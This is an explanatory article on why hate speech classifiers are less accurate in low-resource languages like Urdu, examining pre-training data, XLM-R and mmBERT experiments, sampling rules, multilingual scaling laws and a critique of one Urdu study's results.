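# Why hate speech classifiers are less accurate in some languages, and how much pre-training data explains

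## How hate speech classifiers are built and what makes a language low-resource

Hate speech is abuse that targets people for a group identity such as religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. A hate speech classifier is a computer model that labels a text as hateful or not hateful, sometimes with a further label such as offensive. Social media companies use classifiers to decide which posts to remove or send to a human reviewer, and researchers use them to estimate how much abuse appears on a platform.

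Hate speech classifiers make fewer mistakes in English, Spanish or German than in Urdu, Amharic or Tagalog. The usual explanation, which is plausible, is that a few languages supply most of the unlabelled text from which models learn language during pre-training. But a language can also lack labelled posts, text in the script its speakers type in, or a test good enough to reveal that the classifier is failing.

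### Two ways to build a classifier

Pre-training comes first in either case. Developers collect text, mostly from the web, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train a model to predict either a hidden token or the next one. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Over billions of predictions, the model learns spelling, grammar and which words tend to occur together, but only in languages that appear often enough in the text.

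The older way to build a hate speech classifier is to fine-tune a multilingual encoder, a model such as mBERT or XLM-R that turns text in many languages into numerical representations. The developer adds a small output layer that converts the representation of a post into a score for each class, then continues training on posts that people have labelled. The finished classifier labels a post as hateful if its hate score is above some threshold.

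A classifier trained on labelled posts in one language can be used in others, which is called cross-lingual transfer. This makes lists of supported languages hard to interpret. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) evaluated eight open-source toxicity classifiers, all of them fine-tuned encoders. One supports 102 languages. Its labelled training data is the Jigsaw comment dataset, which was also used to train an English-only classifier in the comparison. The encoder was pre-trained on all 102 languages, but the classifier was trained without labelled examples in most of them.

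A newer way to classify hate speech is to prompt a large language model (LLM), a text-generating model that can follow written instructions. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) gave five LLMs the same standard prompt, which asked them to label text as *Hate*, *Offensive* or *Normal* and included no examples. This is called zero-shot classification, and adding a few labelled posts to the prompt makes it few-shot. The developer needs little or no labelled data, so accuracy depends more on what the LLM learned in training. The prompt's wording also matters a good deal. Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2025), whose study of eight non-English languages is reviewed in *Unseen Harm*, found that different languages do best with different prompts.

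Neither method is clearly better in low-resource languages. Ahmad and colleagues (2025), whose work Kara-Isitt and colleagues also review, got better results on Urdu from an LLM than from BERT, an encoder. But *Translate, then Detect* found that fine-tuned classifiers outperformed LLM judges across the languages tested, and by more in low-resource ones. Both comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, and LLMs have improved a lot since.

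### How researchers score a classifier

Suppose a test set holds 200 posts, 50 of them hateful, and a classifier flags 40.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful (50) | 30 | 20 |
| Harmless (150) | 10 | 140 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, here 30 of 40, or 0.75. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged, here 30 of 50, or 0.60. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. The same calculations for the harmless class give a precision of 140/160, a recall of 140/150 and an F1 of 0.90. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, about 0.785.

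Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes because accuracy can be high even when a classifier misses every hateful post. A classifier that never flagged anything would get 150 of these 200 posts right, an accuracy of 75%, but its F1 on the hateful class would be zero and its macro-F1 would be 0.43. On real platforms hate is far rarer than one post in four, which makes accuracy even less informative.

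Unlike macro-F1, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hateful posts, which raises the true positive rate (TPR), but also flags more harmless ones, which raises the false positive rate (FPR). The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold falls from the highest score to the lowest, and AUC = ∫ TPR d(FPR) is the area beneath it. AUC is also the chance that a random hateful post scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two hateful posts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, then five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83.

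The two measures can lead to different conclusions about a language. If a classifier added 0.2 to the score of every German post, the order of the German posts would stay the same, so the AUC within German would not change, but many more harmless German posts would exceed a fixed threshold. Something similar seems to happen in practice. In *Toxic Bias*, Petter Törnberg, Silvia Giordano and their co-authors examined several datasets and found that Perspective API, Google's toxicity-scoring service, gives German text significantly higher scores than text in other languages, including when they compared translations. German is one of the languages with the most text on the web.

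AUC also tends to overstate how well a classifier performs in use. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compared it with balanced accuracy (the average of recall on harmful and on harmless cases) at each system's actual threshold. AUC was at least as high as balanced accuracy in 42 of the 44 combinations of system and language they scored.

### Where a language runs short

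A low-resource language has little digital text, few labelled datasets, or both, regardless of how many people speak it. The two shortages often occur together, but not always. Too little unlabelled text weakens the encoder or LLM on which the classifier is built. With too few labelled posts, a classifier may process the language well but still fail to recognise its slurs or what its speakers consider insulting. Without a test set, researchers can't measure how often the classifier makes these errors.

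Labelled data is scarce even outside the smallest languages. The Meta researchers searched for human-written, human-labelled toxicity datasets with clear provenance and a permissive licence, and found ten, covering 17 languages. They could find a classifier fine-tuned on data from the same source as the test set for only seven of those languages. The test sets range from 500 posts in Hebrew and 1,501 in Amharic to 21,000 in Brazilian Portuguese, and the small ones make it harder to compare languages. If 100 of 500 test posts are hateful and a classifier catches 70, the 95% margin on its recall is about nine percentage points either way, which is as large as many of the gaps that researchers want to explain.

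Labels also vary in meaning across datasets. Strictly, hate speech attacks a group, while toxic or offensive language need not, but dataset builders use the terms almost interchangeably, and the Meta team pooled them. A score for Thai toxicity and a score for Amharic hate speech therefore measure performance on somewhat different tasks.

Urdu has 246 million speakers but has received very little attention in hate speech research. Kara-Isitt and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all 205 papers from nine editions of the Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, the main specialist meeting in this field, and found none devoted to Urdu or Bengali. More than 100 were devoted to English, six to eight to Hindi and five or six to German. The search would have missed papers that used Urdu data without naming the language in the title or abstract. The same researchers drew 2,572 labelled Urdu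 posts in Perso-Arabic script from three published datasets, but they could not find a hate speech dataset of posts that mix Urdu in that script with English.

### Four meanings of "coverage"

Researchers who blame pre-training for lower accuracy usually say that a model's training data "covers" some languages poorly. Coverage can refer to the amount of text in a language, that text's share of the training data, its script and style, or its quality, and fixing one of these may not fix another.

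The amount of data is the easiest to count. FineWeb-2 is a public collection of non-English web pages, sorted by language. The Meta researchers used its document counts to roughly approximate how well-resourced a language is. The right-hand column below gives each language's share of the 2.46 billion documents in their 17 languages.

| Language | FineWeb-2 documents | Share of the 17 languages |
|---|---|---|
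| Russian | 605.5 million | 24.6% |
| German | 427.7 million | 17.4% |
| Spanish | 405.6 million | 16.5% |
| Arabic | 57.8 million | 2.3% |
| Hindi | 20.6 million | 0.8% |
| Hebrew | 13.6 million | 0.6% |
| Kannada | 2.3 million | 0.09% |
| Amharic | 280,355 | 0.01% |

German has about 1,500 times as many documents as Amharic and about 21 times as many as Hindi. Urdu is missing from the 17 because none of the ten test sets was in Urdu. The number of speakers is a poor guide to how many documents a language has. Hebrew has nearly six times as many documents as Kannada, a language of southern India, though Kannada has several times as many speakers. *FineWeb-2-fao* (2025), the Faroese part of the collection, contains 261,937 documents, about as many as Amharic has, though the Faroe Islands have some 55,000 people and Amharic has tens of millions of speakers. The counts change between releases,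 so little beyond their orders of magnitude is reliable.

A language's share of the training data is distinct from the amount of text it has. If a model were trained on these 17 collections in proportion to their size, roughly one document in 8,800 would be Amharic. Doubling the text in every other language would cut that share by about half without changing the amount of Amharic. Repeating the Amharic text several times would raise its share without adding any new words. Document counts alone cannot show whether a language is hurt by having little text or by being a small part of the mixture.

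Outsiders often cannot test how much pre-training data explains a commercial model's accuracy in different languages, because developers tend to announce the number of languages but not the share of data in each. Two recent guard models (LLMs trained to screen text for harm), PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, are reported to cover 17 and 119 languages respectively. According to Sabadin and colleagues, much of the multilingual data behind these models is machine-translated English safety data. Meta (2026) said its newest moderation systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but did not list the languages or give the amount of training text in any of them. Open collections such as FineWeb-2 do publish counts, but these measure how much text is available, and a given model may have been trained on more or less than that.

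The script and style of the text also matter. Many Urdu speakers type in Latin letters, with no fixed spelling, and switch into English mid-sentence. A model whose training data includes many Urdu news pages in Perso-Arabic script may have been trained on hardly any text like this. Abusive posts differ even more from standard web prose because their writers misspell words on purpose to get past filters. Even in English, a large amount of training data is not enough. Sap and colleagues (2019), in work that Sabadin and colleagues summarise, found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. The labels were partly at fault, since annotators who learned a tweet's likely dialect became significantly less likely to call it offensive.

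Quality is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. Web pages contain menus, spam and text that software has assigned to the wrong language, and collectors have to filter them out. *DCAD-2000* (2025) is a corpus of 2,282 languages, of which only 155 count as high- or medium-resource. Its cleaning method measures features of each document and discards statistical outliers. The features include repetition, the ratio of very common words, the confidence of a language-identification program, and how well a language model predicts the text. The last two come from programs that learned the language from data, so they are probably least reliable in the languages with the least text. Another feature is the ratio of flagged words, and dropping pages full of them would presumably also drop some of the abusive language that a hate speech classifier later has to recognise.

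### Automated moderation in under-served languages

Gaps between languages matter more now that companies are leaving more decisions to classifiers, which used to mainly sort posts for human reviewers. Widely used tools still leave out major languages. Publishers and academics have relied for years on Perspective API, the best-known free tool, which Google's Jigsaw unit runs. Jigsaw's *How it Works* lists 18 languages, including Hindi and Hinglish (a Hindi-English mixture), but not Urdu, Bengali, Amharic or Tagalog. Urdu will not be added, because Jigsaw is closing the service. According to the notice on Jigsaw's *Perspective API*, it will run until December 31, 2026, and users will get no direct help moving to another tool.

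Many of them will presumably turn to open models. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in eleven languages, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models, on telling harmful posts from harmless ones that look similar. The systems did worse than an individual native-speaking annotator in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in romanised Hindi (Hindi written in Latin letters), so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew. A shortage of suitable text could plausibly explain the result for romanised Hindi, but it is a less likely explanation for Arabic, which has almost three times as many FineWeb-2 documents as Hindi.

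The largest change is at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI across its apps and rely less on outside vendors to enforce its content rules. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identified the new tools as LLM-based and the vendors as firms like Accenture, whose staff review posts by hand. People will still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. The change may be happening faster than the announcement implied. The Financial Times reported that by June LLMs had already taken over more than half of all human review requests, and that Meta planned for AI to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain content types by the end of the year. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies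 on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relays that account, including complaints from inside the company that the rollout is too fast and lacks adequate performance measures. Meta rejects the criticism.

Meta's early published results cover scams, impersonation, account takeovers and sexual solicitation, but not hate speech, and they are not broken down by language. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises to switch to AI only where it has consistently beaten the company's existing systems in testing. That standard is demanding in English but could be very low in a language with hardly any reviewers. Facebook had two people reviewing Sinhala during the 2018 anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka, according to a consultancy Meta hired, which is quoted in APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026). APC, a digital rights network,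 also writes that large volumes of Urdu posts inciting violence stay online after users report them, though it gives no figures. Having few reviewers also limits the training data, because Meta trained its moderation LLMs partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals.

The Financial Times also reported that in Meta's internal tests, LLMs made 13% fewer errors than human reviewers on average and found 10% more violations. An average over all posts mostly reflects the languages with the most posts. If poorly served languages accounted for 2% of human reviewers' errors, LLMs could make twice as many errors in those languages and 15% fewer in all others, and the overall drop would still be about 13%.

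## XLM-R: what adding Urdu and Swahili text to pre-training changed

A good way to measure how much pre-training text matters is to change the text while keeping the language and the model the same. Comparing Urdu with English cannot show this, because the two languages also differ in labelled data, script and much else. In 2019, researchers at Facebook AI (now part of Meta) ran a test close to the first kind while building XLM-R, an encoder for 100 languages that many multilingual classifiers still use.

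### Wikipedia text against web text

Earlier multilingual encoders, including mBERT, learned from Wikipedia, which has little text in most languages. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) instead trained XLM-R on CC-100, a filtered collection of web pages with, on average, about a hundred times as much text in low-resource languages. XLM-R beat mBERT by 15.8 points in Urdu and 23.5 in Swahili. But it also has about three times as many parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the added text.

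A smaller experiment in the same paper separates them better. The researchers trained 14 single-language models with the same architecture, two for each of seven languages. One model in each pair was trained on Wikipedia and the other on web text, with up to 60 GiB per language.

The models were tested on natural language inference, not on hate speech. In this task, a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. "A man is selling fruit at the station" implies "Someone is at the station", contradicts "The station is empty" and does neither for "The man is selling mangoes". Random guessing gets a third of the answers right. The test, XNLI, uses the same sentences in every language, so its scores are easier to compare across languages than those from hate speech datasets. But the sentences are standard prose, without slurs, deliberate misspellings or Urdu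 in Latin letters. A model can do well on them and still not recognise an Urdu insult, and XLM-R later failed on Urdu hate speech.

| Language | Accuracy, Wikipedia text | Accuracy, web text | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.5% | 86.7% | 2.2 |
| French | 78.6% | 81.2% | 2.6 |
| German | 80.0% | 81.2% | 1.2 |
| Russian | 75.5% | 78.2% | 2.7 |
| Chinese | 77.7% | 79.5% | 1.8 |
| Swahili | 60.1% | 70.8% | 10.7 |
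| Urdu | 57.3% | 65.1% | 7.8 |

Conneau and colleagues report that the Wikipedia models for Swahili and Urdu did about as well as a randomly initialised model, which skips pre-training and learns only from labelled examples. A model can reach 57% without any useful pre-training because XNLI supplies nearly 400,000 labelled examples, machine-translated from English. The researchers say that learning a BERT model takes at least a few hundred MiB of text.

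The experiment changed the kind of text as well as the amount, since web pages are more varied than encyclopedia articles. The amount probably mattered more, because the other five languages also switched from Wikipedia to web text and gained less than three points each.

Web text closed only part of the gap with English. Urdu was 27.2 points behind with Wikipedia text and 21.6 behind with web text, so its gap shrank by about a fifth. The Swahili gap shrank by about a third, from 24.4 points to 15.9. Pre-training may still explain some of the remaining gap, because the Urdu web collection was less than a tenth the size of the English one.

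Sharing a model with other languages helped Urdu slightly more than web text did, but helped Swahili less. The researchers also pre-trained a model on all seven languages together and fine-tuned it on labelled examples in all seven. With Wikipedia text alone, this model scored 66.7% in Urdu and 68.7% in Swahili, compared with 65.1% and 70.8% for the single-language models pre-trained on web text. The shared model pre-trained on web text scored 71.5% in Urdu and 75.7% in Swahili, so the gains from sharing and from web text partly add up.

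### The languages with the smallest Wikipedias

If an encoder needs a few hundred MiB of text, pre-training should do little for languages below that amount. Wu and Dredze (2020), in *Are All Languages Created Equal in Multilingual BERT?*, tested this across far more languages. Their broadest task, named entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations), covered 99 of mBERT's 104 languages. For each language, they compared mBERT with an earlier system that used no pre-trained language model.

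mBERT lost badly in the 30% of languages with the smallest Wikipedias, those with a compressed archive below about 44 MB. In the four smallest, including Yoruba, its average F1 was 82.2 out of 100, against 93.1 for the older system. In the group with 22 to 44 MB, which includes Swahili, the scores were 77.4 and 83.2. Languages with 177 to 354 MB were the first clear beneficiaries among those with published group averages, at 91.3 against 84.7. Urdu, with an archive of 88 to 177 MB, scored almost the same either way (96.2 and 96.4).

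Labelled data partly explains this. The named entity dataset was built automatically from Wikipedia, so a language with a small Wikipedia also had few labelled examples. When Wu and Dredze included both Wikipedia size and the amount of labelled data in one regression, more labelled data still predicted a higher score, but a larger Wikipedia predicted a slightly lower one. They concluded that they could not tell from the statistics why mBERT does poorly in these languages.

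They also trained single-language models for Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba to test whether sharing a model with 103 other languages lowered mBERT's scores. If it did, a model trained only on Mongolian should have scored higher than mBERT. The best one scored 58.9 in Mongolian, compared with 64.7 for mBERT and 76.4 for the system without pre-training. Pairing Afrikaans with Dutch, a close relative with over ten times as much text, raised the Afrikaans score from 90.9 to 91.9, still below mBERT's 93.4. For the smallest languages, then, training alongside other languages helped, and the shortage of text was the more serious problem.

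These results allow a rough estimate of how Urdu would score with as much pre-training text as English. Wu and Dredze cite earlier work on English in which multiplying the text by a given factor added about the same number of points each time. Urdu gained 7.8 points from the switch to web text. If that switch multiplied its data by 40, as it did for Mongolian, and Urdu follows the same rule, the further tenfold increase needed to match the 60 GiB of English would add about five points. Urdu would then reach roughly 70%, still some 17 points behind English. This estimate is probably too low, because part of the 40-fold increase may only have brought Urdu to the size at which pre-training starts to help. But more text alone would close the gap only if the estimate were far too low.

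### How scarce text weakens an encoder

Low-resource languages are at a disadvantage even before pre-training, when a program builds a shared vocabulary from the strings that occur most often in the mixed text. Common English words get a token each, but an Urdu word that is just as common among Urdu speakers may appear too rarely in the mixture to get one, so the model reads it as several fragments. Wu and Dredze found that only about a quarter of mBERT's 115,000 vocabulary entries occur at all in the Yoruba Wikipedia, and many of the entries that low-resource languages do use are rare in them. When Conneau and colleagues enlarged a model's vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 entries, shrinking the rest of the model to keep the total parameter count constant, average XNLI accuracy rose by 2.8 points.

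Each token starts as a random list of numbers, which training adjusts mainly when the token appears. A token that appears only a few dozen times, in a few kinds of sentence, ends up with a poor representation. More passes over the same sentences eventually stop helping. Wu and Dredze's Mongolian and Yoruba models stopped improving at predicting hidden words in new text and began to memorise their training text. Poor representations would presumably hurt a hate speech classifier most on slurs. If a slur is split into fragments of harmless words, the model has no distinct meaning for the slur until it trains on labelled posts that contain it.

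Scarce text also weakens alignment between languages. A classifier fine-tuned on English posts can work in Urdu only if the encoder gives similar representations to English and Urdu sentences with similar meanings. XLM-R gets no translations during pre-training, so it has to learn this correspondence indirectly, by using the same layers for every language. It learns to transfer between languages later than it learns to work within one. For *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models*, Blevins, Gonen and Zettlemoyer (2022) retrained XLM-R and saved 39 checkpoints. In most languages, inference within the language came close to its best level after 100,000 of the 1.5 million updates, while transfer from one language to another took 274,000 on average.

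In the same study, transfer on XNLI depended much more on the amount of text in the language being tested (a rank correlation of 0.63) than on the amount in the language that supplied the labels (0.18). This fits the idea that scarce text weakens alignment. But the two hardest languages to transfer into were Swahili and Arabic, and Arabic is not short of text, with 28 GiB in CC-100. Within-language accuracy on XNLI correlated with the amount of pre-training text at 0.77 and with grammatical distance from English at −0.78. With only 15 languages, and most of the well-resourced ones European, it is hard to separate the effect of text from that of grammatical distance.

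All languages in the model share the same parameters, so adding languages without enlarging the model leaves less capacity for each. Conneau and colleagues named this the "curse of multilinguality". Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially in Swahili and Urdu, because the model could reuse what it had learned from the added languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every test language. Average accuracy across the seven test languages was 71.8% for a model pre-trained on 7 languages and 67.7% for one pre-trained on 100. A wider 30-language model matched the 7-language one, but an even wider 100-language model was still less accurate. The researchers attributed this to keeping the vocabulary at 150,000 entries.

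### Sampling scarce text more often

Developers can choose how often a model trains on each language. The usual rule is

p_i = n_i^α / Σ_j n_j^α,

where p_i is the probability that the next batch comes from language i, n_i is the amount of text in that language (Conneau and colleagues counted sentences), and α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 1, each language gets batches in proportion to its text. With α = 0, all languages get the same number. Conneau and colleagues tried several values on a 100-language model and found that high ones favoured English and French, while low ones favoured Swahili and Urdu. The best overall was 0.3.

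With α = 0.3, a language with 50 times as much text as another gets 50^0.3 ≈ 3.2 times as many batches. The smaller language's extra batches repeat the same sentences, so the model makes about 15 (50^0.7) passes over its text for each pass over the larger collection. In general, if English has r times as much text as another language, the model makes r^(1−α) passes over that language's text for each pass over English.

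The table applies the rule to the sizes that Conneau and colleagues list for CC-100, using GiB in place of sentences.

| Collection | Size | Tokens | English text per unit of this text | English batches per batch, α = 0.3 | Passes per English pass, α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 300.8 GiB | 55.6 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Urdu | 5.7 GiB | 730 million | 53 | 3.3 | 16 |
| Swahili | 1.6 GiB | 275 million | 188 | 4.8 | 39 |
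| Urdu in Latin letters | 0.5 GiB | 85 million | 602 | 6.8 | 88 |

Sizes in GiB understate the shortage of Urdu-script text, because Urdu letters take two bytes each and English letters take one. English has 76 times as many tokens as Urdu script. Romanised Urdu has less than an eighth as many tokens as Urdu script, and its 0.5 GiB is barely above the researchers' minimum.

Blevins and colleagues report that XLM-R used α = 0.7, not the 0.3 given in the original paper. At 0.7, the values in the last two columns of the table swap. The model trained on about 16 English batches for every Urdu one, and went through the Urdu text about three times for each pass through the English text. So XLM-R repeated text from languages with little data less, and trained on it much less often, than its paper implies.

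How much is a repeated sentence worth? Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted a formula for this. If a language has U distinct tokens and the model reads D of them in total, counting repeats, then the first pass counts in full, and after that the effective amount is

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1)))/λ].

The constant λ sets how fast repeated text loses value. If λ = 0.5, for example, five passes over a text are worth as much as one pass over 2.7 times as much distinct text. Fifteen passes are worth 3.0 times as much, which is the ceiling however long training continues.

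Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, fitted formulas to small models and used them to predict the results of a much larger model trained on 200 languages. Formulas that ignored repeated training text predicted poorly, and the worst errors were in languages where the model had read far more tokens than there were distinct tokens in that language. Adding a repetition term cut the overall error from 0.316 to 0.173.

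### What newer scaling laws say about adding languages

A scaling law is an equation that predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text, from the size of the model and the amount of training text. ATLAS is the largest public attempt at one for multilingual models, with 774 training runs, models of up to 8 billion parameters and more than 400 languages. Its law for the curse of multilinguality is

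L = L∞ + A·K^φ/N^α + B·K^ψ/D^β.

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and A, B and the exponents are fitted constants (this α is unrelated to the one in the sampling rule). The middle term is the loss from the model being too small, and the last is the loss from having too little text. Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11, so each added language makes a model of a given size slightly worse, and ψ = −0.04, so each added language slightly reduces the amount of text needed in each of the others.

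Together these imply that a developer who quadruples the number of languages can keep the loss constant with a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. Each language then needs 32% less text than before. This saving may not apply to Urdu, because the fit samples all languages equally and treats a token that the model reads for the tenth time as though it were new. That assumption is least accurate for the languages with the least text.

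Not every language benefits from sharing a model with others. Longpre and colleagues measured transfer by how many tokens a model trained half on one language and half on another needs to match a model trained only on the second. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in their main comparison, and pairs that share a script did better on average than pairs that do not. But Urdu and Pashto had significant negative transfer with every other language. They measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest, so individual scores are uncertain. Still, the Urdu finding seems to conflict with the 2019 result, in which Urdu gained from a shared model. The 2019 models were far smaller and the Urdu collection was tiny, so there was probably more to gain from sharing.

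There is less agreement on why the curse occurs, but some evidence points to limited capacity. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) studies models that read text as images and so have no vocabulary to divide among languages. Scores in four original languages still fell as the researchers added others, even though the amount of text per language stayed fixed. A larger model more than recovered the loss. Dag and colleagues got a similar result with mixture-of-experts models, which store many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. With 32 experts, the penalty for going from 12 to 200 languages was 83% smaller than in an ordinary model with as many active parameters and as much text per language. However, in one representative case, restoring the average loss after adding languages still left many of the original languages worse off.

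Other work suggests that a shortage of capacity is avoidable or only apparent. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that, under its definition of a perfect multilingual representation, the capacity needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. In practice the curse still appears, and its size depends on the data, the computing power and the evaluation. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual data curation, attributes many apparent capacity limits to low-quality text. These accounts are compatible, because a model trained on noisy pages may need more parameters than one trained on clean ones. A larger model can compensate for low-quality text or a shortage of capacity, but companies can use larger models more easily than researchers who build a classifier on whatever open encoder they can run.

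### Newer encoders

XLM-R remained the standard large multilingual encoder for years. Marone, Weller and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a successor, mmBERT, on 3 trillion tokens in 1,833 languages. During training, they lowered the sampling exponent from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3 and expanded from 60 languages to 110 and then to the full set. One aim was to avoid training on scarce text more than about five times. Urdu's share of the tokens rose from 0.18% in the first phase to 0.43% in the second, while English's fell from 34.5% to 12.1%. mmBERT's base version averages 77.1% on XNLI, compared with 74.6% for XLM-R's base version in the same tests.

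The last phase used only about 100 billion tokens, but it improved question answering in Faroese and Tigrinya, which the earlier phases had left out. Marone and colleagues found that including the two languages raised the F1 score by 15.4 points in Faroese, from about 59 to about 75, and by 12.1 points in Tigrinya, from about 18 to about 30. The researchers expected the model to learn Faroese quickly because it had already been trained on Icelandic, a close relative. Tigrinya, a relative of Amharic written in the same script, still ended far behind. Developers can add text to a finished model in a similar way by continuing its pre-training on chosen languages, which researchers call language-adaptive pre-training.

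Few other new encoders cover this many languages. MrBERT (Tamayo, Lacunza and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 languages and programming code, and the multilingual model in *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) covers 46. Marone and colleagues also report XNLI scores by language for the small version of mmBERT, which reaches 85.8% in English, 67.9% in Hindi and 72.6% in Turkish. In 2019, XLM-R's base version, which has about twice as many parameters, scored 85.8%, 72.4% and 74.2% in the same three languages. The small mmBERT matches it in English but does worse in Hindi and perhaps slightly worse in Turkish, which a developer comparing only their English scores would miss.

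## English, Spanish and Urdu tweets: a gap blamed on pre-training data

The XLM-R experiment changed the pre-training text and measured the effect, though on an inference task rather than on hate speech. Studies of hate speech usually compare scores across languages instead, find a gap and suggest a cause. Usman, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) did this for English, Spanish and Urdu in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches*. Their best scores in Urdu were lower than those in English and Spanish, which they attribute to limited pre-training data and tweets that mix Urdu with English. Both could well be problems for Urdu, but many of the numbers in their tables fit that explanation badly, and the worst Urdu scores almost certainly have another cause.

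### The design and the headline scores

The researchers gathered tweets posted between January 2024 and February 2025 by searching X for insults and for neutral words such as "hope" and "support". They kept 10,193 of an initial 58,000. Three native speakers per language labelled each tweet as hateful or not, and the researchers used the majority label. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.83 in English, 0.82 in Spanish and 0.80 in Urdu, so inconsistent labelling probably explains little of the gap.

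Next they used Google Translate to translate each language's tweets into the other two languages, and merged the translations with the originals. This gave them an English set, a Spanish set and an Urdu set, each with versions of all 10,193 tweets. They also built a joint set with all three languages. They tested on about a fifth of each set, 2,039 tweets.

| Language | Original tweets | Hateful | Best macro-F1 | Best model |
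|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3,834 | 47% | 0.87 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Spanish | 3,162 | 44% | 0.85 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Urdu | 3,197 | 51% | 0.81 | Qwen 2.5 72B |
| Joint | 10,193 | 48% | 0.88 | Qwen 2.5 72B |

The best models were LLMs that are now several generations old. The six-point gap between English and Urdu is too large to be chance, since the 95% margin of error on 2,039 tweets is less than two points either way for each score.

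The researchers also tested encoders and a group of older methods, the best of which was a support vector machine (SVM). The SVM, a simple classifier, received only word counts, adjusted so that words found in many tweets count for less. It has no pre-training, so it learns which words go with which label only from the labelled tweets.

### What a constant answer scores

If too little pre-training data were lowering scores on Urdu, XLM-R should do better there than an encoder pre-trained only on English, because XLM-R's pre-training text included about 730 million tokens of Urdu. Both encoders should also do at least roughly as well as the SVM. The table lists macro-F1 on the English and Urdu sets.

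| Model | Pre-trained on Urdu? | English | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM on word counts | No pre-training | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| BERT | No | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| RoBERTa | No | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| XLM-R | Yes | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| ELECTRA | No | 0.83 | 0.31 |

XLM-R did worse than two encoders that had learned almost no Urdu, and all four encoders did far worse than the SVM.

A macro-F1 of 0.36 is close to what a classifier would score by giving every tweet the same label. If 50 of 100 tweets are hateful and a classifier labels all 100 hateful, its recall on the hateful class is 1 and its precision is 0.5, so its F1 on that class is 0.67. Its F1 on the harmless class is 0 because it never picks that label, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.33. If a share p of the tweets belongs to the class that the classifier always picks, its macro-F1 is p/(1 + p). The Urdu test set has 1,088 tweets in one class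 and 951 in the other, so always picking the larger class scores 0.35 and always picking the smaller one scores 0.32. Labeling tweets by coin toss scores about 0.50.

XLM-R and ELECTRA therefore scored within about a point of a classifier that always gives the same answer, and BERT and RoBERTa did about as well as random guessing. Knowing little Urdu would not alone explain scores this low, because a model could still learn from some 8,000 labelled tweets that certain strings tend to appear in hateful ones, which is all the SVM does. An encoder that scores 0.36 has apparently learned nothing useful from the labels.

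Encoders sometimes fail in this way. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, count a fine-tuning run as failed if the model ends up no more accurate than always choosing the most common class. They fine-tuned the large version of BERT 25 times per dataset, changing only the random seed. In failed runs the training loss hardly moved, because the updates to the model's lower layers had shrunk to almost nothing. Cutting the training data to 1,000 examples caused many more failures, but nearly all of these disappeared when they trained for as many steps as before. Raising the learning rate gradually at the start and correcting a known bias in the optimiser's early steps also prevented most failures.

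XLM-R can fail in the same way. In *AmericasNLI* (2021), a study of inference in Indigenous languages of the Americas, the large version of XLM-R did not converge at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Even at a quarter of that rate, models trained on translated data failed for two languages with every random seed, scoring about 33% on a three-way task, no better than guessing.

Unlucky seeds don't fully explain the Urdu scores, though. Mosbach and colleagues saw no instability in the base size of BERT, and Usman and colleagues used base-size models. All four of their encoders also failed in Urdu but trained normally in English and Spanish. This suggests that a fault affected all the Urdu runs, perhaps in how the text or the labels reached the encoders.

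XLM-R's accuracy is also listed as 0.36, which makes the result more suspicious. Giving the same answer for every tweet would be right 47% or 53% of the time, depending on the answer. Limited knowledge of the language cannot explain 36% accuracy on a two-way question, because reversing all the model's answers would raise its accuracy to 64%. The labels may have been swapped at some step, or whoever made the table may have copied one number into all four columns.

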